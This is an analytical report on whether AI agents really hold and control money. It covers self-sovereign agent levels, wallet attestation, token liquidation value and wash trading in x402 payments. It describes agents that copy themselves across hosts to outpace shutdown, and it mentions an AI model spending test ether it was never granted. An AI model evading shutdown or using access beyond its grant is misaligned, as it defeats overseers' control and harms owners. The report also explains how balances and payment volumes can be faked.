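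Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what such an agent would need. They define a self-sovereign agent as one that sustains itself without ongoing human participation, and they list four properties:

- Operational independence: it can work without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it can acquire, manage and spend enough to keep running without a fixed sponsor.
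- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its tools and strategies when conditions change.

They arrange the route to this point in four levels. A Level 1 agent uses tools but depends on a human sponsor for its accounts and computers. Level 2 begins when the agent controls its own funds and expects to cover its costs:

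E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries

Here E[R] is expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and the right-hand side is the total spending over that period on running the model, outside services, server rental, blockchain fees and retries after failures. Gifts do not count as revenue, so an agent that was given $5 million and earned nothing would fail the test every week, though it could pay its bills for a long time.

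A Level 2 agent runs on a particular host, and Qu and colleagues note that shutting down that host can disable the agent however much money it has. A Level 3 agent does not depend on one host because it rents new machines, copies its keys and memory to them, and continues there. Its lineage can survive if new working copies appear faster than people take them down, which Qu and colleagues write as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own code and methods as defenders respond.

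In this view, money matters mainly because it can pay for copies of the agent. An agent that has found a hosting company with no identity checks is harder to stop than a richer agent that cannot pass such checks.

Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility but acknowledge that none fully exists yet. They offer little evidence on earnings. In one test of freelance projects, the agents completed 2.5% of the work to the required standard, though the test used 2025 models and so probably understates what current agents can do. They also cite one man's report that his agent earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. They describe Truth Terminal as managing a cryptocurrency wallet, but Ayrey managed it.

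Qu and colleagues' discussion of wallets gives a further reason to doubt that the first such agents would be independent of people. Each copy could have its own wallet, all the copies could share one with the developer, or each could keep some money and pass the surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the shared and taxed versions to come first because developers profit from them. With a shared wallet, the developer can withdraw the funds the copies need to run. A taxed agent keeps its working capital out of the developer's reach, so the developer could receive a steady income from a system they can no longer stop.

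They suggest that the law should be able to freeze or seize such an agent's funds, but also write that nobody can disable a crypto wallet at the protocol level. These statements are compatible only for assets with an issuer, such as stablecoins, and an agent that expected a freeze would have a reason to hold assets without one.

### What attestation would prove

An enclave could partly answer the question that Yu and colleagues could not. In a process called remote attestation, the hardware calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of the program it has loaded and signs a statement that includes the hash. If the program creates its wallet key inside the enclave and includes the wallet's address in the statement, an outsider can link the address to the code. The outsider then compares the hash with that of the published source code and reads the code to see whether anyone can export the key or order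 a payment. If nobody can, that is good evidence that the program made any payment from that address.

This evidence depends on the hardware. Allen and colleagues mention the assumptions that the manufacturer built the chip as promised, without keeping a copy of its secret key, and that nobody has found a way to break into the chip. The evidence also depends on access to the code. If the developer keeps the code private, a matching hash proves only that some particular program ran. Allen and colleagues describe a possible remedy in which a language model inside an enclave inspects the private code and publishes a report linked to its hash. They leave open how reliably the model would catch code written to fool it.

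The attested program may also be only a small part of the agent. Many agents query a commercial model on another company's servers. Attesting the program that sends the queries and signs the payments would not cover the model that makes the decisions, so the company could change the model without changing the program's hash.

Updates can also leave a developer in control of the wallet. Developers need to fix bugs, so they may arrange for a new version of the program to inherit the old version's key. A developer who can do this alone effectively controls the money, because the new version could send all of it to the developer. An observer might notice that the program's hash had changed, but perhaps only after the money was gone. If the developer gave up the power to update, the agent's independence would be much more convincing, but people would have knowingly lost their ability to correct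 the agent.

Even with attestation, the host keeps some power over the agent. If the developer pays for the machine, cancelling the contract stops the agent. If the agent pays from its wallet, it can keep running after the developer loses interest, but it still needs a hosting company willing to keep it. Switching the machine off does not recover the money. If the key exists only inside that machine's enclave, the tokens may be stuck at the address.

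A dishonest host could also interfere less noticeably, through the rollback attacks that Allen and colleagues describe. The host interrupts an enclave, returns it to an earlier saved state and gives it different inputs. The agent forgets what happened in between. In principle, a host could show an agent one set of market news, see that it declined to trade, and try again with another set. Researchers have designed defences in which several enclaves jointly track the latest state, but Allen and colleagues warn that systems relying on a blockchain for this often handle the details incorrectly.

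Finally, attestation does not establish that the agent chose its own goal. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue high-level objectives set by a developer and do not rewrite them, so even their Level 4 agent would be working towards a goal a person picked. An outsider can read that goal if it is in the published code. But if the developer sent it as a message after the program started, the attestation would show only that the agent signed its own payments, not whose goal they served.

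## How much of a displayed balance could be spent?

Even an agent with sole use of its private key can spend only what somebody will accept as payment or buy. If the wallet is full of obscure tokens, that may be a small fraction of the dollar total on a block explorer. The dollar figure in a headline may not describe the wallet at all, because people use "worth" for quantities that differ enormously:

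- *Market capitalisation* is a token's latest price multiplied by its circulating supply, the number of tokens that nobody has locked or destroyed. It covers every holder's tokens.
- *Marked value* is the latest price multiplied by the quantity in one wallet.
- *Liquidation value* is the money that the wallet's owner would get by selling that quantity to the buyers and pools that exist.

Websites that track tokens list market capitalisation, block explorers show marked value, and headlines use either. The viral $150 million figure for GOAT was a market capitalisation, and the "AI millionaire" stories relied on marked value. Liquidation value is the closest of the three measures to what an AI could spend, but it is rarely reported, partly because it depends on how and when the owner sells.

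Marking a large holding at the market price overstated its sale value long before memecoins existed. Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012) point out in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* that a market price is only the price of the next small sale. Each sale pushes the price down, so selling 10% of a company brings in less than ten times as much as selling 1%.

Sometimes a coin with a listed price isn't trading at all. Mongardini and Mei (2025), in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, collected prices for about 20,000 memecoins in October 2024 and checked them again three months later. Nearly a third of the coins (6,462) had exactly the same price because nobody had traded them in between. Trackers still listed those prices because the coins' liquidity pools were open. A wallet holding only these coins would have shown an unchanged dollar balance.

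### Selling into a pool

Many small tokens trade mainly in liquidity pools. A common design is the constant-product pool, in which the quantities of the two tokens, multiplied together, must stay the same through every swap. Agent tokens from Virtuals Protocol, for example, move to these pools once they are large enough.

Suppose that a pool holds x tokens and y dollars (in practice, dollar stablecoins). The price of a token is then y/x. Someone who sells d tokens to the pool receives p dollars, and the rule requires

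(x + d)(y − p) = xy

Solving for p gives the proceeds of the sale:

p = y·d / (x + d)

The marked value of the same tokens was d·y/x. Dividing the proceeds by the marked value gives the share that the seller recovers:

share recovered = x / (x + d)

The share of the marked value that an owner can recover depends only on the size of the holding relative to the pool's stock of the token. An owner with as many tokens as the pool recovers half.

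Suppose a pool holds 10 million tokens and $500,000, so the price is 5 cents, and an agent's wallet holds 100 million tokens. A block explorer shows the wallet's balance as $5 million. Selling all the wallet's tokens into the pool would bring in $500,000 × 100/110, or about $454,545, which is 9.1% of the displayed balance before fees. The pool would then hold 110 million tokens and about $45,455, so the price would have fallen 99%, to roughly 0.04 cents.

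| Tokens sold to the pool | Marked value | Proceeds before fees | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $50,000 | $45,455 | 90.9% |
| 10 million | $500,000 | $250,000 | 50.0% |
| 100 million | $5 million | $454,545 | 9.1% |
| 1 billion | $50 million | $495,050 | 1.0% |

An agent whose holdings grew from 100 million tokens to a billion would appear to have gained $45 million, but it could get only about $40,500 more by selling them to the pool. The same formula gives a more precise figure for Heron, the hypothetical trading agent with 40 million self-issued tokens priced at 12 cents. A pool with $150,000 in it would also hold 1.25 million HERON at that price, so Heron's tokens would sell for about $145,000. Adding its $200,000 in stablecoins, Heron could spend about $345,000 of its displayed $5 million.

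Trackers also publish a figure called liquidity, which is easy to misread. *Enhancing Meme Token Market Transparency* (2025) defines it as the total value of the tokens in the pool, including the token people want to sell. The two sides of a constant-product pool have equal value at the pool's own price, so the pool in the example would show $1 million of liquidity, although sellers could never take out more than $500,000.

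A sale in February 2026 gives some idea of how large the gap can be. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given an experimental trading agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 of Solana's native token, SOL. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, strangers then created a memecoin called LOBSTAR and gave the agent 5% of the supply. When a user on X asked for 4 SOL to treat his uncle's tetanus, the agent tried to send him about $300 worth of LOBSTAR but sent its entire holding of about 53 million tokens. Pash explained that a crash had erased the agent's memory of the gift, so it mistook the whole balance for a small purchase it had just made.

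Those tokens had a marked value of about $441,000. The recipient reportedly sold them all within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, or 9% of the marked value. The close match with the worked example is a coincidence, since the reports do not describe the pools he used. The percentage is also uncertain, because ForkLog put the marked value at about $250,000, which would raise the percentage to 16%. The price was moving quickly, and by the time SolanaFloor wrote its article, the same tokens were marked at almost $550,000.

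The larger number has entered the records. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the holdings as "worth $441,000". Anyone using such entries to add up how much money AI agents have handled or lost would be adding values based on market prices.

### A billion dollars from a thousand

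Marked value is least reliable when the agent's project issues the token, because the project chooses both how many tokens the wallet holds and their initial price.

A project could create 1 billion tokens, put 1,000 of them into a new pool with $1,000, and leave the rest in its agent's wallet. At the pool's price of $1, the wallet's 999,999,000 tokens would have a marked value of just under $1 billion. If the agent sold all of them, the formula gives proceeds of $999.999 before fees, all of it from the $1,000 the project itself deposited.

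The project can pick almost any other number just as cheaply. If it puts a single token into the pool with the $1,000, the price is $1,000 and the wallet is marked at about $1 trillion. Nobody has to buy anything or be deceived, and every entry on the blockchain is correct. The project can also raise the price later by trading with itself, which takes little money when the pool is small. *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens* (2026) gives an example in which a purchase that adds 10% to one side of a pool raises the price of the other token by 21%, and the displayed value of every wallet's holding of that token rises by the same percentage.

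Absurd valuations are common among real memecoins. Mongardini and Mei found 47 with a reported market capitalisation above $1 billion. A few, such as Dogecoin, had large and genuine markets, but more than half had less than $1,000 of liquidity. One coin, catgirl, had almost no liquidity despite a reported market capitalisation of $151 billion, nearly three times that of Dogecoin.

A token can also be impossible to sell even when its pool contains money. A honeypot is a token whose code lets people buy it but stops them from selling it. In *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025), honeypots made up 94% of the new tokens' total market value, measured after each token's first ten swaps. The study also describes rug pulls, in which the people who supplied a pool's money withdraw it and leave the other holders with nothing to sell into. An AI agent that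 buys new tokens could easily collect both kinds of token, and a tracker that doesn't check for them would add them to the agent's balance at full price.

These cases rule out using a simple threshold on marked value as an alarm. If an observer investigated every agent with more than $10 million in marked value, anyone could trigger an investigation by paying for a few transactions, whether as a joke or to promote a coin.

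### The treasuries of ten agent projects

Real agent projects are less extreme than the billion-dollar example, but the gap between a project's market capitalisation and its treasury can still be very wide. For ten projects, Yu and colleagues list the peak market capitalisation, the peak treasury value and the three largest treasury holdings. The ratios below are each project's peak market capitalisation divided by its peak treasury value.

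| Project | Peak market capitalisation | Peak treasury | Ratio | Three largest holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliza (formerly ai16z) | $2.72 billion | $22,963,939 | 118 | degenai, fxn, ai16z |
| Aiccelerate DAO | $275.0 million | $171,956 | 1,599 | SOL, bAInance, Ropirito |
| Vader AI | $142.6 million | $27,470 | 5,193 | ETH, USDC, VIRTUAL |
| Big PharmAI | $57.9 million | $694,838 | 83 | BIO, SOL, Big PharmAI |
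| ICM | $28.4 million | $152,874 | 186 | CPT, SPLAT, ICM |
| Axelrod | $22.7 million | $2,244 | 10,112 | VIRTUAL, ETH, cbBTC |
| bAInance Labs | $7.8 million | $691,561 | 11.3 | WSOL, kotopia |
| TOPKEK | $2.3 million | $1,446,523 | 1.6 | SOL, Kolwaii, CRISPR |
| kotopia | $1.1 million | $1,065,964 | 1.04 | SOL, USDC, koto |
| Ribbita | $428,160 | $25,317 | 16.9 | ETH, USDC, DEGEN |

Yu and colleagues write that Vader AI and Axelrod both had ratios of market capitalisation to treasury above 10,000. Their own figures give about 10,100 for Axelrod but only about 5,200 for Vader AI. The correction hardly affects their argument, since a reader who took Vader AI's market capitalisation for the agent's own money would still overstate its treasury by a factor of more than 5,000.

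The two peaks in each row fall on different dates, so the ratio in the table may not match the ratio on any actual day. For nearly all the projects, the treasury peaked days or weeks after the market capitalisation. When the market capitalisation peaked, the treasury was below its own peak, so the ratio that day was higher than the one in the table. The ratio was lower than the one in the table by the day the treasury peaked, because the market capitalisation had fallen.

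Yu and colleagues compare these ratios with those of large decentralised-finance services such as Aave and Uniswap, which are below 1. That comparison is rather unfair to the agents, because the denominator for those services is users' deposits rather than the services' own treasuries. Listed companies that hold cryptocurrency are a better comparison. Yu and colleagues report that these companies trade at one to three times the value of their assets, and most of the agent projects are far above that too.

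The treasury column needs its own discount because it values tokens at recorded prices, which a sale might not bring in. Yu and colleagues found that small tokens dominated most of the portfolios. They write that every project had at least one token with a market capitalisation under $10 million among its top positions, while the established organisations they checked had only tokens above $50 million in theirs. Vader AI and Axelrod seem to be exceptions, at least in their three largest holdings, which are drawn from ether, a stablecoin, a bitcoin-backed token and VIRTUAL, the currency of the Virtuals platform. When a token had no recorded price on a given day, Yu and colleagues carried the last known price forward, so a token that had stopped trading could keep its old value in the profit figures. They also capped extreme prices, but this doesn't account for the difficulty of selling a token.

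Some treasuries also held their own project's token. Eliza's top three holdings included ai16z, and ICM's and Big PharmAI's lists include tokens with the projects' own names. When the price of such a token jumps, the project's market capitalisation and the value of its treasury both rise, but the project receives no money. Other treasuries seem to have held each other's tokens. Aiccelerate DAO held bAInance, and bAInance Labs held kotopia. All these prices peaked at around the same time and then fell together, so the treasuries were much less diversified than the variety of tokens suggests.

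For the same reason, a low ratio is weak evidence that a project is well funded. The treasury of kotopia nearly matched its market capitalisation, but if much of the treasury was in tokens with tiny pools, both figures were inflated. The treasuries of Vader AI and Axelrod, the projects with the most extreme ratios, would have been the easiest to spend, but they peaked at $27,470 and $2,244.

### Getting more than the pool offers

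The pool formula describes an immediate sale to one pool, and a patient owner may get much more. In 2021, for example, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave a large quantity of the memecoin Shiba Inu to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. According to TodayOnChain's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group*, he expected the gift to raise only $10 million to $25 million because the market was shallow. The institute got roughly $500 million, at least twenty times as much. Buterin knows these markets about as well as anyone, so an outsider's estimate of liquidation value could also be far too low.

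Gradual selling can produce such results, but only if new buyers arrive. In a pool that nobody else uses, splitting a sale into pieces makes no difference, because the final quantities depend only on the total number of tokens sold into the pool. Suppose instead that the owner of the 100 million tokens sells 1 million, then waits until other people have bought them from the pool at rising prices, which restores the price to 5 cents. Each round brings in $45,455, so a hundred rounds bring in about $4.5 million, or 91% of the marked value. Practically all of that money comes from the new buyers. The marked value was a good estimate here because people were going to buy about $4.5 million worth of tokens, which nobody could have predicted from the pool. Most agents' tokens probably lack the kind of demand that Shiba Inu had.

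For assets with steady trading, Caccioli and colleagues offer a formula that takes returning buyers into account:

liquidation value = marked value × (1 − ⅔·I), with I = Y·σ·√(Q/V)

Here I is the expected fall in price by the end of the sale, Q is the quantity sold, V is the daily trading volume, σ is the typical daily price movement, and Y is a constant close to 1. If an asset typically moves 5% a day and an agent sells a tenth of a day's volume, the price should fall by about 1.6% and the agent should lose about 1% of the marked value. An agent with a modest amount of ether would be in roughly this position, so its displayed balance is close to what it could spend.

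The formula is much less useful for a new memecoin. Caccioli and colleagues say it holds only for orderly sales that move the price by less than about 20%. They also recommend measuring volume over a long period, perhaps six months, but LOBSTAR was only a few days old when the agent gave its tokens away. A memecoin's recorded volume may also be fake.

A private sale avoids the pool. Truth Terminal's foundation sold Fartcoin this way, and a buyer who expects the price to rise may pay far more than the seller could get from the pool. But the buyer can work out that amount too and ask for a discount. An AI selling its own project's token would also have to persuade someone to take the whole risk of reselling it.

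Borrowing could bring an owner far more money than selling the tokens. If a lender accepts the 100 million tokens as collateral at their marked value of $5 million and lends half of that in stablecoins, the agent receives $2.5 million, more than five times the $454,545 that a sale would bring. If the agent never repays the loan, it keeps the money and the lender has to sell the collateral. *Toxicity Bounds for Dynamic Liquidation Incentives* (2025) models such sales and derives how much they reduce the value of the remaining collateral. With this pool, selling the first dollar's worth of tokens lowers the marked value of the rest by about $20. A lender who understood this would lend less than the tokens would bring in a sale.

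A large loan against such a token is therefore usually the lender's mistake. But the borrower's stablecoins are real, and an AI that found a careless lender would have acquired them. Debt can also make a balance overstate what an agent owns, and one that trades with borrowed money could show a large balance and own nothing. Caccioli and colleagues calculate that an investor whose holdings are nine times their own money will go bankrupt by selling everything if the sale lowers the price by more than about a sixth.

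Finally, an agent may be able to pay people directly in its token. After its mistake, Lobstar Wilde set X users tasks such as writing poems and visiting landmarks, and sent roughly $500 worth of LOBSTAR to those who showed they had done them. The agent got a little human labour this way without selling any tokens. This works while the payments are small and the recipients think they can sell the tokens, but a company that rents out servers would probably want to be paid in something with a steadier price.

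### Stablecoins, lock-ups and freezes

Stablecoins can be sold for almost their full displayed value, so an agent with $50,000 in stablecoins may have more to spend than one with $5 million in a token it issued itself.

The main risk to a stablecoin balance is a freeze. The issuers of the major dollar stablecoins can add an address to a blocklist in the token's smart contract, which then rejects any transfer from that address. The tokens stay at the address, so a block explorer may still show the full balance. The owner can usually spend nearly all of a stablecoin balance's marked value, but after a freeze can spend none of it until the issuer lifts the freeze.

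Lock-ups restrict what a holder can do with tokens, either by agreement or by code. Projects often give founders and investors tokens on a vesting schedule, which releases them over months or years. *Token vs Equity for Startup Financing* (2024) notes that vesting often prevents venture capitalists from selling all their tokens at once. An agent's tokens can be restricted in the same way. They may be locked in a separate smart contract, where someone looking only at the agent's wallet would miss them. Alternatively, a tracker may count the locked tokens as if the agent could sell them today.

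When a holding is large and its pool is small, a lock-up reduces the immediate sale value by a smaller proportion than the share of tokens locked. Suppose 75 million of the 100 million tokens in the worked example are locked for a year. The agent can sell the other 25 million for about $357,000, only 21% less than it would get for all 100 million, because the last tokens in a large sale sell for almost nothing. With stablecoins, locking three quarters of the balance would reduce what the agent could spend by three quarters.

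## How does wash trading distort the figures?

Wash trading means trades or payments between parties under common control that make activity or a price look real. Usually, one trader or group trades among related accounts, which US regulators typically treat as market manipulation (Fortune, 2025). Researchers at Columbia University studied Polymarket, a prediction market whose trades are on a public blockchain, and flagged 14% of its 1.26 million wallets. They estimated that wash trading may have made up around 60% of all trading in December 2024, 5% in May 2025 and 20% in early October 2025.

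Wash trading easily inflates an agent's payment volume and the revenue its project reports. It can also raise the value of a token holding at market prices, but it doesn't increase a stablecoin balance.

### Volume and revenue without new money

Suppose the operator of Heron, the hypothetical trading agent, owns two addresses and puts $100 in stablecoins in the first. A script sends the money back and forth between them until it has made 1,000 transfers. The blockchain now shows $100,000 of volume. The second address has received $100 500 times, so the project could claim that Heron has earned $50,000. But the two addresses together still hold only $100, minus fees, and all of it is in the first address because the last transfer returned it there.

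Wash trading inflates volume and gross receipts because they count the same money every time it moves. A balance counts it once, but adding up balances from different times can still count it repeatedly. If the operator passes the same $100 through ten addresses and a tracker adds up each address's peak balance, the total is $1,000.

### Doubling a balance through the price

Self-dealing can do far more to a balance held in a thinly traded token. The pool in the earlier worked example had 10 million tokens and $500,000, and an agent's wallet held another 100 million tokens with a marked value of $5 million. Suppose the operator uses a second wallet to buy tokens from the pool. Under the pool formula, the price doubles once the dollar side has grown by a factor of √2:

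cost = $500,000 × (√2 − 1) ≈ $207,107

The second wallet receives about 2.93 million tokens, and the price rises from 5 cents to 10. The agent's wallet has not traded, but its marked value is now $10 million. Each dollar the operator spent added about $24 to the displayed balance.

The operator can get most of the money back. If nobody else has traded in the meantime, selling the 2.93 million tokens back to the pool returns the whole $207,107 before fees. With a fee of 0.3% per swap, buying and selling the tokens costs roughly $1,000 in total. The price then falls back to 5 cents, but a tracker that reports peak values will still show the $10 million.

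Keeping the price up is riskier, because the operator has to leave the money in the pool, where other holders can take some of it. If one of them sold 1 million tokens at the doubled price, the operator would recover only about $165,000.

The operator cannot inflate liquidation value this way. Before the purchase, the operator could have sold the 100 million tokens to the pool for $454,545. Afterwards, selling the tokens in both wallets would bring in about $661,652. The increase of $207,107 is exactly what the operator spent on the purchase.

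### How $24 million became $1.6 million

The most detailed evidence of inflated activity among AI agents concerns x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for web services in stablecoins. Coinbase launched it in May 2025. When a program requests a paid resource, the seller's server replies with a price, and the program signs an authorisation to pay. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee. Nearly all the payments are in USDC, Circle's dollar stablecoin.

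In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that AI agents had made $24 million of payments in 30 days, citing x402.org, the x402 protocol's own website. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, compared that figure with blockchain data from the analytics company Allium, which showed roughly $3 million for the same period. The total fell to $1.6 million after he applied a wash-trading filter that Lucas Shin had built at Artemis, another analytics company.

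The wash trading filter accounts for only $1.4 million of the $22.4 million (93%) fall. The rest is the gap between the x402.org and Allium figures, some of which may come from old data. In July, *Half of x402's Transaction Volume Is Artificial* (Vaughn, 2026) gave the protocol's latest 30-day figures as 75.41 million transactions and $24 million. In late August, Solana Compass gave the same 75.41 million transactions for the latest 30 days.

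A live count would not stay the same for a month. The published rate is also far too high for 2026, according to *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which found only 25.3 million x402 payments between the start of January and 23 June on Base, the protocol's main blockchain for most of its history. Traffic had come near the published rate in November and December 2025, so x402.org was probably still displaying a figure from then.

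Two accounts of Artemis's December 2025 estimates give similar figures for the share of transactions that were artificial, but very different figures for the share of dollar volume. CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* reports that Artemis's Shin linked about 48% of transactions and 81% of dollar volume to artificial activity. Around the same time, the crypto newsletter Bankless reported his findings as 47% of transactions but only 14% of volume.

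The total behind the 81% is also doubtful. CryptoRank puts it at more than $335 million, with about 89% of it (nearly $300 million) on Base. Ling and colleagues found $44.1 million on Base in a census that ran until June 2026, so Artemis's total probably included many transfers that were not x402 payments.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same as any other USDC transfer that uses this kind of signed authorisation, because the request and the price are never recorded on the blockchain. Ling and colleagues found $772 million of such transfers on Base, of which $44.1 million came through 30 known facilitators. Filtering by facilitator still doesn't show who was paying whom. Dune, a blockchain data platform, uses facilitator addresses and transfer patterns to label x402 payments as business-to-business commerce with "high" confidence, and its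 documentation describes no filter for self-payment.

### Later estimates and who made them

Later estimates mostly cover the protocol's whole life instead of one month. Visa's study with Artemis came out in July, according to The Block's *Visa says stablecoins will power micro-commerce in AI agentic economy* (2026). Hodge's *Who’s Actually Paying?* (2026) analysed payments on three blockchains for TRM Labs. The crypto custody company Copper published its own adjustment in *Opening Bell* (2026). The blockchain analytics company Chainalysis released totals in October, which appear in FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026).

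| Source | Period | Before adjustment | After adjustment | Interest in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Higher, but not in Visa's summary | $15.0 million | Visa funded the study and contributed to another agent-payment protocol |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, Base only | $44.1 million | Between $0.19 million and $20.3 million | University researchers |
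| Copper | October 2025 to July 2026 | $52 million | About $29 million | Copper stores crypto for institutions |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million | TRM Labs sells blockchain monitoring |
| Chainalysis, from FintecDaily | To September 2026 | Over $50 million | None reported | Chainalysis sells blockchain analytics |

The unadjusted totals are fairly close, but the adjusted ones vary widely and measure different things. Visa and Artemis exclude the wash and test activity they could identify. Hodge removes suspicious flows and then estimates how much of the remainder came from AI agents, which he puts at 0.6% to 7.5% of the $25.6 million, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. Ordinary scripts can also use x402, and they leave the same record as agents do.

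The estimates may agree partly because they share sources. FintecDaily reports Chainalysis's totals for all chains as more than 165 million transactions and $50 million, as of September. TFTC reports that Coinbase gave the same two numbers in April. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* covers another Visa and Artemis figure, and adds that roughly 4,000 wallets make about 90% of the adjusted spending.

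Nearly all these authors have a commercial interest. Levine is an investment partner at a16z crypto, part of Andreessen and Horowitz's venture capital firm. Artemis gets some of its money from Visa, which funded their joint study and sponsored an episode of Stablecoin Stats in which Shin discussed his filter. Investors and payment companies would normally prefer large numbers, so the fact that they published small ones is some evidence in their favour. Analytics companies have the opposite incentive, because unreliable raw data gives customers a reason to buy their tools.

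### How the filters work

The simplest filter flags self-payments, where the same address is both buyer and seller. Ling and colleagues traced 27.1 million self-payments in November 2025 to three wallets, which all stopped within the same two seconds. Self-payments totalled about $23 million, over half of the dollar value on Base. Copper apparently found the same episode, since it attributes 44% of its $52 million total, also about $23 million, to Base wallets that paid themselves that month.

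A second kind of filter tracks where the money goes after the sale. Artemis, for example, flags cases in which the seller's funds cycle back to the buyer. A third kind looks for wallets that received their starting money from the same address, which suggests that one operator set them all up. Hodge uses cruder filters. He removes self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and all sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

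Many traditional warning signs are useless here. On an exchange, an account that trades at regular intervals in identical amounts looks suspicious, but an agent that buys data at a tenth of a cent per request does exactly that. Shared funding is weaker evidence too, since a company that runs agents for its customers may fill all their wallets from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore rely mainly on whether the money reaches anyone outside the group of linked wallets. They sort the payments on Base into three groups:

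- *Fictitious* payments go from a wallet to itself, or circulate in a group of wallets from which nothing leaves. They make up 21.2% of payments and 54.1% of the dollar value.
- *Internal* payments stay within a group of linked wallets, but some money leaves the group. They make up 63.8% of payments and 16.8% of the value.
- *Unattributed* payments reach someone outside any group that the researchers could identify. They make up 15.0% of payments and 29.1% of the value.

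The table's upper limit, $20.3 million, is everything outside the fictitious group. The lower limit, $187,861, is the unattributed money that reached services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue.

The largest internal group resembles the $100 example. A service called lnpay received 31.6 million payments worth $415,765 from wallets that shared a funder, and it sent 98.34% of the money back to that funder. Counting the incoming payments as revenue would credit lnpay with $415,765, although all but $6,917 was returned. Ling and colleagues argue that such payments are not evidence of independent buyers. They do not call this fraud, because a company could be keeping internal accounts for real customers.

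Faking payments was also nearly free. Ling and colleagues estimate that the network fees for all 136.7 million payments on Base totaled about $356,000, and the facilitators covered these fees. Operators had a reason to fake payments, since the tracking website x402scan ranks services by number of transactions. Traffic had its biggest sustained fall when the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, although some operators were shutting down their wallets at about the same time.

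### How the filters go wrong

Artemis keeps its detailed rules private because projects could use them to avoid detection, according to *x402 on Polygon* by the crypto research company Four Pillars. This is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the results or knowing when the rules have changed. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* cites an Artemis count of 4.85 million transactions in December 2025, the peak month. Four Pillars reports an average of 1.43 million real transactions a day that month, or about 44 million in total. If both numbers come from Artemis, the company must have changed its filter or its definition of a transaction, and outsiders cannot tell which.

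Publishing a detection rule can help wash traders evade it. Ling and colleagues' method deliberately does not treat funding from the same large exchange as a link between wallets, so a careful operator could fund each wallet separately through one. The three wallets behind the November self-payments got their first money from exchanges, and the researchers caught them only because the wallets paid themselves. Hodge's minimum of ten buyers would not stop anyone willing to create ten wallets.

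Filters can also misclassify honest activity as fraud. CryptoRank and Bankless both note that some of the traffic Artemis flagged came from teams testing their products. A team that repeatedly pays its own service to test it produces the same record as one that does so to climb a leaderboard.

A burst of traffic on the Polygon blockchain in January 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate wash trading from real payments. Four Pillars found that 30 new wallets made 91.8% of the 2.1 million transactions it examined. Nearly all the transactions sent one cent to the same address, which belonged to AISA, a platform that sells data to agents. Each wallet made about 3,800 payments a day, around the clock, until they all slowed sharply at the start of February. Together, the 30 wallets had sent only about $19,000. Four Pillars could not decide whether this was a large test by real agents or an attempt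 to inflate AISA's numbers. Artemis's filter evidently accepted most of these transactions, since Artemis counted about 2.2 million "real" transactions on Polygon in those two weeks.

The sources also disagree about the largest services. Bankless reports that Artemis singled out AISA, x402secure and LucyOS as having almost no artificial activity, but these appear to be the businesses behind the largest internal groups in the university census. The name on lnpay's product page is AIsa Payment Gateway, and x402secure matches the web address of t54, which Ling and colleagues group with LucyOS. Only 0.9% of that group's payments reached anyone outside it. Artemis may have information about real customers behind these wallets, or its filter may have missed the shared funding.

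For the same reason, a falling share of flagged transactions is ambiguous. The artificial share in Artemis's data averaged 64% between November 2025 and early February 2026, and Four Pillars later reported that it had dropped to the 20% range. Perhaps the fake traffic stopped when it became less profitable. The remaining operators may also have become better at hiding it.

### What this means for balances

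These corrections matter a great deal for estimates of AI agents' earnings based on transactions or revenue, but much less for a stablecoin balance. An operator can still raise one wallet's balance by transferring its own stablecoins there, but the tokens are real and the agent may be able to spend them. An audit would correct for this by counting net external inflow, which is the money received from unrelated parties minus the money sent back to them.

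Tokens with small pools are the main exception, so an analyst needs to check their recent trades as well as the size of their pools.

Even genuine x402 volume is a poor measure of whether agents are accumulating money, because it mostly measures what they spend. An agent that buys data all day may make thousands of real payments, each of which reduces its balance.

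## Did the money come from the AI's work or from human speculation?

Suppose an analyst excludes wash trades and the operator's own transfers from a wallet's history, and $100,000 from unrelated people remains. That money may still be weak evidence that the AI can gather resources, because the senders might be strangers advertising a coin rather than customers paying for the agent's work.

### Seven kinds of inflow

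| Inflow | Example | What it implies about the AI's own ability |
|---|---|---|
| Operator deposit | The $50,000 in SOL that Nik Pash gave Lobstar Wilde | Nothing |
| Gift | The memecoins that strangers sent to Truth Terminal | Perhaps a talent for attracting attention, but many senders only want publicity |
| Sale of a self-issued token | Eliza, which raised its capital through the ai16z token | Little, unless the AI created and promoted the token itself |
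| Fees on other people's trading | Grok's share of the fees on DRB | Little, because fees depend on how much people trade, whatever their reason |
| Trading gains | A profit beyond what simply holding the same assets would have made | Skill, if it lasts long enough to rule out luck |
| Payment for services | An unrelated customer buying data or writing | An ability to make something people want |
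| Theft | The OpenAI research model that spent someone else's test ether | An ability to find and use access that nobody granted |

Theft is the most worrying of these, even when the sum is small. An agent that steals $500 is more worrying than one that receives a $5 million gift, because the second agent may have done nothing to get the money.

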